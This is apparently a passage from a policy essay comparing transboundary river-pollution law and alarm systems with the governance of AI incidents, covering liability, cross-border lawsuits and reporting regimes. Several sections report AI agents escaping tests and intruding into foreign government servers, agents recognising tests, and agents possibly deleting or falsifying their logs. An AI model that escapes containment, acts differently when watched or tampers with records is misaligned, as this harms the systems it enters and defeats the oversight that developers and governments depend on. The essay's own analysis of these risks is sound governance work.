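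At Baia Mare, these rules would have let Hungary claim compensation without proving fault, and an insurer would have had to pay even after the companies collapsed. But the rules would have capped liability at about half of Hungary's $102 million claim, and the compulsory insurance would have covered even less.

The protocol needs 16 ratifications to enter into force, and only Hungary has ratified it. EU members had less reason to ratify after a 2004 EU directive made operators pay for restoring nature, although that directive does not compensate private victims. Industry would have had to buy more insurance, and upstream governments had little to gain. Hungary had more to gain than most countries because it receives most of its river water from its neighbours.

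The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, took a softer approach. Its 2006 principles call on states to ensure "prompt and adequate compensation" when a hazardous activity in one state causes damage in another. States should make operators liable without proof of fault, require them to have insurance and, where appropriate, set up industry funds. If these sources don't cover the compensation, the state where the activity took place should ensure that more money is available. Foreign victims should have the same access to courts as local ones.

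The principles are not binding, and they cover activities that cause harm through their physical consequences. An AI agent that shuts down a hospital's ventilators might fall under them, but one that copies files from a server probably would not.

### Liability for AI in Europe and the United States

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a company can be liable for a defective system even if the company was not careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence. If a case is so complex that proving a defect or its effects would be excessively difficult, the court can presume them once the victim shows they are likely. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against its importer or representative in the EU.

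These rules would have done little for the victims of the 2026 accidents. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury and damage to private property or data, so a ministry could not recover the cost of cleaning its servers. The directive also does not make a company liable for a product it never put on the market, such as an internal research agent.

A second EU law might have filled part of this gap. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, including those by companies and public bodies. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's carelessness had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year.

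The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so victims rely mostly on state law about negligence and defective products. Courts have not settled whether an AI system is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, but the parties settled before trial. Since January 2026, a law in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has prevented developers from arguing in their defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

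A US federal computer crime law lets victims sue for the cost of responding when someone intentionally enters their computer without permission. But it excludes claims about negligently designed software, and a developer whose agent escaped from a test would deny intending the intrusion. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million, but they go to the state, not to the victims.

No claim for damages over the 2026 intrusions appears to be public. Smalley and Greig mention none in their account of the Australian breaches. The money OpenAI promised Australia for cyber defences was voluntary, so it was more like Sandoz's research fund than compensation.

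### An Australian health department sues

Suppose an American developer's AI agent escapes from a test in San Francisco and breaks into a Victorian Department of Health database in Melbourne. No patient records leak. The department spends A$1 million investigating the intrusion and restoring the database, and A$2 million replacing the outdated system. It could sue in either country.

| | In Victoria | In California |
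|---|---|---|
| Can the court hear the case? | Yes, because the damage occurred there, unless the developer shows that the court is clearly inappropriate | Yes, because the developer is based there |
| Which law applies? | The law of the place where the wrong occurred, probably Victoria | The court weighs the interests of both places |
| How does the department get the developer's logs? | Through an order of the Victorian court, or by asking an American court for help | Through broad pre-trial disclosure |
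| How does it collect the money? | From the developer's assets in Australia, or through a second case in California | Directly |

Unlike the French fisher, the department could not choose the law. The developer might argue that the wrong occurred in San Francisco, where its staff set up the test badly. The department would reply that the agent entered a server in Melbourne.

To win a negligence claim, the department would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused its loss. Causation should be easier to prove than it was for Rotterdam, because the two sets of logs would probably record what the agent did, minute by minute. Carelessness would be harder to prove, because the department would need to know how the developer had isolated the test and what other developers were doing at the time.

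The type of loss could be a bigger problem, because nobody was hurt, nothing physical broke, and Australian courts are cautious about awarding damages for purely financial loss. The department could also argue that the agent interfered with its property, but the courts have not settled how far such a claim covers electronic access.

If the department overcame these obstacles, it would have a reasonable case for recovering the A$1 million. The A$2 million is more doubtful, because the department needed a new system anyway. The growers were in a similar position and recovered part of their equipment costs, but that was under Dutch law. The developer could also ask the court to reduce the damages because the department had neglected its security.

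A large developer would probably pay a judgment, because it wants to keep doing business in Australia. If it refused, the department would have to ask a California court to enforce the judgment. Australia and the United States have no treaty on enforcing civil judgments, but California law generally lets its courts enforce a foreign money judgment if the proceedings were fair and the foreign court had proper authority over the defendant. The developer could contest that authority, especially if it had stayed away from the trial. It might argue that its sales in Australia had nothing to do with an internal test.

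The same California law does not cover foreign fines. If Australia's planned regulator fines a developer that has no assets in the country, the regulator may be unable to collect the fine, while a victim with a judgment for damages could collect those damages. But hiring lawyers on two continents could easily cost more than the A$1 million that the department was likely to win. Private claims therefore make sense mainly after serious damage, or if many victims sue together.

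### Tran's proposals and the river record

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, looks for better models in vaccine compensation, financial rescues and nuclear power. Tran suggests that AI will probably need a combination of strict liability, compensation funds, rules that direct all claims to one responsible party, and risk-sharing between states, but does not propose a specific institution. Tran does not discuss the river cases, but they offer a way to test the analysis.

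Strict liability would have made less difference on the Rhine than one might expect. The growers won without it, and Amsterdam and Rotterdam failed largely because they could not prove who had caused which damage. Strict liability would help more with AI intrusions, where the logs can show the cause but the victim knows little about the developer's precautions. Tran worries that developers may be unable to prevent unpredictable harm and that strict liability could slow the industry down. This objection is weaker when an agent breaks into a computer during a test, because the developer decides whether the agent has internet access.

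Insurance and funds would address the problem at Baia Mare, where the companies responsible could not pay. The largest AI developers can afford most claims, but a small firm that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model may not be able to. Tran describes three layers of cover under the Paris Convention on nuclear liability: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member states together. Tran also warns that public money can leave taxpayers with the losses while companies keep the profits, a complaint the Dutch also made about paying for the Alsace mines.

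Nuclear treaties direct all claims to the plant's operator, which spares victims a search through a chain of companies. Directing claims to one party would be simple for an internal agent, which the developer both builds and runs, but Tran thinks it may be close to impossible for an open-weight model that several firms have modified. That party may also be unable to pay. At Baia Mare, the obvious party was Aurul, which could not have paid the claims without insurance. The nuclear treaties also limit claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. An AI treaty that copied this rule would take away the choice that the growers won in 1976 and send every victim of an OpenAI agent to an American court.

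Funds that pay without proof of fault may be the only realistic option for slow harm in poor countries. During the COVID-19 pandemic, one such scheme compensated people injured by vaccines even where courts and insurers were weak, but its administrators still had to decide whether the vaccine had caused the injury. A court could use the Rhine's salt measurements to calculate a company's share of the damage, but nobody has comparable data for a chatbot that gives slightly worse advice in Khmer.

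Tran expects rivalry between the United States and China to make any treaty difficult. American companies wanted liability rules for nuclear power because they feared claims they could not pay, and they were reluctant to build reactors until a 1957 law combined strict liability with insurance and government backing. The Kiev Protocol, by contrast, offered operators along rivers mostly new costs, since few of them had ever lost a large case to foreign victims. This suggests that AI developers are more likely to accept strict liability and compulsory insurance, in exchange for a liability cap and one set of rules, if they have reason to fear the courts of the countries where they do business.

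## Where the comparison with a river fails

The Dutch growers could trace their losses to the potash mines because the salt could only flow downstream. Much of the river commissions' work depends on this predictability. Water moves downhill at a few kilometres an hour, past neighbours who know each other, and most pollution weakens along the way. AI agents don't behave like this, so some of the river rules would fail if governments copied them unchanged. For a few tasks, the arrangements for nuclear accidents, epidemics or computer worms are a better model.

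### No fixed direction

On the Danube's website, a fixed table can determine who receives a warning, because the countries downstream of Austria never change. Nobody can write such a table in advance for an AI agent, which can run in California and enter a server in Australia one day and one in Germany the next. Tracing an incident to its source one country at a time, as the Danube countries do, fails for the same reason. A border station would also be of little use, because agents do not all pass through one point.

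The developer can often fill this gap afterwards, since its logs normally record which servers an agent contacted. If nobody can tell which countries are at risk, as with a malicious package in a public repository, the sender can warn all of them, much as the Rhine's search notice goes to all seven centres. But if each of 190 countries sent the others one notice a month, every office would receive about six a day, most of them irrelevant. Separate labels for warnings and for information would therefore matter even more than they do on the Rhine.

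### Seconds instead of days

After the Sandoz fire, the Dutch had more than a week to prepare. An AI agent can enter a server and copy a file in seconds, so forecasting its arrival is pointless, and three hours is far too long to wait for confirmation during an attack. Only precautions at the source, such as cutting a test off from the internet, or good security at the target can protect the first victim.

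An alarm that comes too late for the first organisation attacked can still protect others. If an agent got in through a flaw in widely used software, other organisations can fix the flaw before anyone uses it against them. River alarms can also come too late for places close to the source. After the Baia Mare spill, the warning protected drinking water but could not save the fish.

Agents also act much faster than people can notice what they are doing. A river-style alarm would be too slow to stop an agent while it was acting, but in the Medicare case it would still have arrived weeks before OpenAI's email.

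### Copies instead of dilution

The Danube's reporting thresholds assume that a large river dilutes a spill. A program that copies itself follows a different rule. Starting from one copy, the number of copies after time t is

N = 2^(t/d)

where d is the doubling time. In January 2003 a computer worm called Slammer doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first. At that rate, one copy becomes 75,000, roughly the number of machines it infected, in under two and a half minutes. In practice the worm clogged the network and slowed itself down, but it still reached 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. A large river makes a spill less dangerous, while a large network gives a worm more targets, so a threshold based on quantity makes no sense.

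Leading AI models cannot themselves spread the way the Slammer worm did. Slammer was 376 bytes long, while a large model takes up hundreds of gigabytes and needs expensive chips. But an agent could write a small program that spreads, and people can copy an open-weight model as often as they like.

Not all river pollution dilutes either, since mercury builds up in fish and arsenic in mud. A more useful reply is to base the duty to report on the kind of event. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose that three kinds should go straight to other governments even if nobody has yet come to harm:

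- An AI system helps someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone steals a model's weights.
- A developer loses control of a system.

The scheme can count a loss of control without evidence of injury, because a developer may see the event but not the harm that follows elsewhere. The Medicare intrusion would probably have counted as a loss of control, although it injured nobody. Another rule groups small incidents with a common cause, so that many minor cases can together count as severe. In a trial on ten incidents, the result was international coordination for five, a lesser alert for two and no international response for three. The scheme worked best for sudden, severe events in which the AI's role was clear.

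### Agents that notice a test

A chemical behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but some agents in the AI institutes' joint exercise showed signs of recognising the test. This weakens the Danube method of comparing laboratories, since even matching scores may be a poor guide to how an agent behaves outside tests.

The people who pollute rivers do adapt to monitoring. A ship's crew can empty its tanks at night, and a plant manager can tidy up before an inspection. Regulators respond by running stations that sample around the clock and by visiting unannounced. AI developers and governments could likewise rely less on tests and more on records of agents' ordinary work.

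This reply is only partly convincing. The crew can hide the ship but not the naphthalene in the water, whereas an agent may be able to delete or falsify the record of what it did. To prevent this, developers would have to store logs on a separate system that agents cannot access and that accepts new entries but no changes.

### Companies that hold the gauges

Any government on the Danube can take its own water sample at its border. The fullest record of an AI intrusion is a private company's log, usually in another country. AI incidents also have no direct equivalent of a monitoring station that two governments run together, like the one at Weil am Rhein. A government that receives a negative answer to a search notice also has no sample of its own to check it against.

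Private polluters are nothing new, though. A private company ran the Trail smelter, and many factories' permits require them to measure their own waste water and report the results. Governments could require AI developers to keep their logs for a fixed period and open them to inspectors. The victim's server logs could serve the same purpose as a water sample taken downstream.

The difference matters most if the upstream government does nothing. A river carries the evidence to the border even if nobody has inspected the factory. But if the victim misses an intrusion, as Services Australia did, the developer may hold the only usable record.

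### Warnings that help attackers

Unlike a spill report, a report on an AI intrusion may describe a flaw that thousands of organisations have yet to fix, and some of the governments receiving it run their own hacking operations.

The risk that a warning will be used for an attack is greatest between states that are both sources and victims, such as the United States and China. Germany cannot use a Swiss spill report against Switzerland, but a Chinese official who learned of a flaw in hospital software could use it either to protect Chinese hospitals or to attack American ones. States that are both sources and victims still want warnings in return, as states on a river do, but they also have a reason to withhold their own.

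Computer security teams handle this by separating the warning from the details. They label messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, whose main levels are:

- Red: only for the people who receive the message.
- Amber: also for others in their organisation, and its clients, who need to know.
- Green: for the wider security community.
- Clear: for everyone.

A first notice to a foreign government could state that an agent had entered a system, when this happened and whom to call. A description of the flaw could follow under a red or amber label, for the people who have to fix it. The labels depend on trust because no one can make a recipient respect them, so a rival government would often receive only the short notice. That would still be more information than Australia had for 83 days.

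### Three other alarm systems

Governments and security experts already run alarm systems for harm that can reach almost any country. The International Atomic Energy Agency passes on warnings of radioactive releases under the *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986). The World Health Organization does the same for epidemics under the International Health Regulations (2005). Computer emergency response teams have no comparable treaty and cooperate mostly by choice. All three treat their members alike, so they do not need a fixed upstream side.

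| | Nuclear convention | Health regulations | Computer emergency response teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must warn | The state where the accident starts, including for private operators | The state where the event occurs | Nobody under a common world rule; national laws vary |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after the state has assessed the event | None in common |
| Who hears if any country could be next | States at risk; the IAEA also tells its members | WHO, which informs the other states | Teams around the world, through their own networks |
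| Harm that copies itself | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| An opponent who adapts | Not covered | Germs mutate but do not plan | Covered |
| Who holds the evidence | The operator, though other states can measure fallout | Hospitals and laboratories in the affected country | Victims and software companies |
| Confidential warnings | Allowed | Usual at first | Routine |
| How outsiders can check on a silent state | By measuring fallout, with no right to inspect | WHO can use unofficial reports and demand a reply within 24 hours | Only with the data they hold themselves |

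### The nuclear convention at Fukushima and in the Urals

The nuclear convention followed a failure to warn. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the convention that September, during the Cold War. It needed the consent of only three states, so it came into force in October, five days before the Sandoz fire. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* now lists 136 parties, four of them international organisations.

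Negotiators could reuse much of the text for AI. Each state must warn others about accidents at private facilities under its control, keep a contact point open at all times, and respond promptly to an affected state's questions as far as is reasonably practicable. It need only send the information it has at the time and add to it later. The main weakness for AI would be the trigger, because the duty covers only releases that could matter for radiation safety in another state, and the state with the accident is the first to judge this. For anything smaller, a warning is voluntary.

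The earthquake off Japan on 11 March 2011 tested the system. IAEA (2011) gives the times, in UTC:

- 05.46: The earthquake strikes.
- 06.42: The IAEA activates its emergency system, after its own seismic experts warn of possible damage to four nuclear plants.
- 07.21: Staff reach Japan's official contact point.
- 08.06: The first message for other governments goes up on a secure website.
- 08.56: The first government asks about the safety of Japan's reactors.

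Other governments had a message within two hours and 20 minutes. It helped that the IAEA had its own experts watching for earthquakes and a Japanese number to call. Even in a disaster on this scale, Japan supplied its information under the convention's voluntary article. Six days later the agency's head flew to Tokyo and stressed the need for timely official information. The agency also posted staff there to improve communication. Another 37 countries eventually sent their own radiation measurements.

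The convention did much less when no country reported a release. In the autumn of 2017, laboratories in at least 14 European countries detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance not normally found in air. According to *Detection of traces of ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France*, a notice from the French nuclear regulator ASN, the amounts were harmless in France and the other European countries, but no government had told the IAEA that it was the source. Computer simulations suggested that the ruthenium came from the southern Urals. *Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution* (2017) reported that Russia's weather service had measured 986 times the usual background level near the Mayak nuclear plant, while the state nuclear company denied any incident.

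A Russian institute set up an international commission, which met twice in 2018. European regulators asked for on-site measurements but did not get permission, according to ENSREG's *Release of Ruthenium-106*, and the commission reached no joint conclusion. Still, the Europeans could show that a release had happened and roughly where, because every country can run its own air filters. An AI version of the convention would lack that safeguard unless victims could detect intrusions themselves.

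### The health regulations from COVID-19 to Ebola

The health regulations are better suited to a harm that copies itself. A state must report even a single case of four diseases, including smallpox and SARS. For other events, officials answer four questions: is the impact serious, is the event unusual or unexpected, could it spread to other countries, and could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade? If at least two answers are yes, the state must report the event. Gomez and colleagues modelled their list of AI incidents that must always be reported on the list of four diseases.

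WHO does not have to wait for a government to report an outbreak. On 31 December 2019 its staff found a public notice from health officials in Wuhan about a cluster of pneumonia cases. They asked China for details the next day and received them on 3 January, although the rules call for at least an acknowledgement within 24 hours. Acting without a formal report from China gave the world an earlier start, but it was not enough to prevent the pandemic.

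Reporting can also bring punishment. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant, and dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days. Dutch laboratories later found the variant in samples from before the announcement, so the restrictions came too late to keep it out of the Netherlands. A developer state might likewise expect other countries to ban the product if it reported an AI incident.

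In the Ebola epidemic of 2026, the warnings have probably helped neighbouring countries more than Congo, where it began. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) describes a patient who travelled from Congo through Uganda to Kenya and died on 5 October, the day WHO learned of the case. Kenya and Uganda began tracing the patient's contacts. By mid-November Kenya had started the 42-day countdown to declaring its outbreak over. Uganda had already stopped an earlier chain of infections, and WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) commended it for doing so quickly. Uganda's long experience with Ebola must have helped too.

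WHO had counted 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in Congo by 17 November. Of the 720 most recent deaths, 452 happened outside treatment centres, a sign that health workers were finding many patients too late. A duty to report within 24 hours does not help with disease cases or AI intrusions that nobody has detected.

The regulations also spread more widely than the Kiev Protocol, which has a single ratification. A change to the regulations binds every state that does not object by a deadline. The latest amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, and WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025) counts 196 states under the regulations. The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July, a day before the deadline, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing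 countries, notes that a few other states also refused, mainly to protect their sovereignty. An AI agreement that worked the same way could gain members quickly, but the country with most of the leading developers could still stay out.

### Response teams and the WannaCry worm

Carnegie Mellon University set up the first computer emergency response team in 1988, after a student's experimental worm disabled much of the early internet. Such teams are the best fit for AI incidents of the three models, because they already deal with software, adaptive attackers and flaws that must stay secret for a while.

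The WannaCry worm of 2017 used a flaw that the US National Security Agency had discovered and kept for its own hacking until someone stole its tools. Microsoft released a fix in March, and the English health service's IT body told hospitals in March and April to install it. On 12 May the worm encrypted more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office later found that it had disrupted at least a third of England's NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. The health department had no formal way of checking whether the trusts had followed the warnings.

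A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, slowed the WannaCry worm the same day. He noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered web address, and he registered the address. The worm stopped spreading wherever it got an answer from there. This came too late for the first hospitals, but it spared many organisations that the worm had not yet reached, particularly in the United States.

The attack also disrupted communications, which a river spill cannot do. Some hospitals lost their email or shut it down as a precaution, and staff used WhatsApp on their own phones instead. An alarm system for AI incidents would need a backup that does not depend on the computers under attack.

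Response teams cooperate quickly when they trust each other, but they cannot require a company to tell them anything. An AI alarm would need both the duties that the nuclear convention and the health regulations create for governments and the teams' technical skill and habit of secrecy.

### Harm without an event

All three systems respond to events, so they would miss a chatbot that gives slightly worse advice every day. Gomez and colleagues call this kind of ongoing harm a standing condition. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. An alarm triggered by that figure would never stop. Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing from banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal change in how often the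 harm occurs, how severe it is or whom it affects.

The river comparison works better here than the other three. The Danube countries can see a slow rise in nitrogen from their yearly loads, without waiting for an accident. But they first agreed on how to measure nitrogen, and AI companies have not yet agreed on how to measure psychological harm.

### Borrowing functions or whole institutions

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) argues that governments should ask which functions AI governance needs rather than look for one institution to copy. The company reached this view after consulting experts on bodies that oversee aviation, nuclear power, finance and science. It lists four functions: managing global risks, setting common standards, building scientific agreement and widening access to the technology. One body can carry out many functions, as the IAEA does, or a network of bodies can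 divide them, as in finance and as Microsoft expects for AI.

Microsoft sells AI, so it has an obvious reason to prefer a loose network to a single inspectorate. But it also proposes requiring developers, including Microsoft, to notify their governments when they train highly capable models, and having governments share this information with each other.

The idea has support beyond industry. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Many authors thought it inappropriate to copy any single institution, and several wanted to combine functions from different ones. Some recent authors still argue for something closer to a whole institution:

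- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) regards the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents for rules that need enforcement and inspections.
- *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) answers the complaint that the IAEA has failed. Its first inspection rules covered only research and small power reactors, and it now has 178 member states and carries out intrusive inspections.
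- *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also starts from the IAEA, but warns that AI moves faster than diplomacy and that companies may capture a new agency.
- *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) treats both the nuclear and the health systems as references for an AI framework.

The opponents think the differences are too large. As Hatz summarises their case, AI is a general-purpose technology that is hard to detect, mostly in private hands and changing fast, and governments disagree about its dangers. Hatz includes among these critics Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), who doubt that a broad agreement is likely before the major powers see a shared interest in restraint. In reply, the 2025 paper defending an IAEA for AI argues that the key states already agree to a remarkable degree on the national security risks.

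Tran gives a different reason for caution, which also applies to comparisons with rivers. Tran sorts risks by how complex they are and how long the response takes. A nuclear accident is relatively simple but has long effects, a financial crash is complex and fast, and environmental damage is complex and slow. AI can cause harm of every type, so a system designed for one type will suit only part of the problem. The Rhine alarm fits an escaped agent much better than it fits an AI-driven market crash.

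Hatz thinks comparisons can be useful even when the fields differ, because we can learn from finding out why an old solution would fail. Hatz concedes that AI may change faster than researchers can settle on the right comparison. Some of the differences may therefore grow. For example, if agents learn to hide their traces well, river-style tracing will lose much of its value.

Microsoft's approach is the more practical way to learn from the river commissions, since nobody needs a Danube treaty to adopt a confirmation rule. But many functions depend on others. A three-hour deadline requires an office that is open at night, and a search notice works only if the providers have kept their logs. The IAEA's inspections were also part of a bargain: states that accepted them received help with nuclear power. If an AI scheme copied the reporting duties but left out the help, a country like Laos would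 have little reason to pay for an alert centre.
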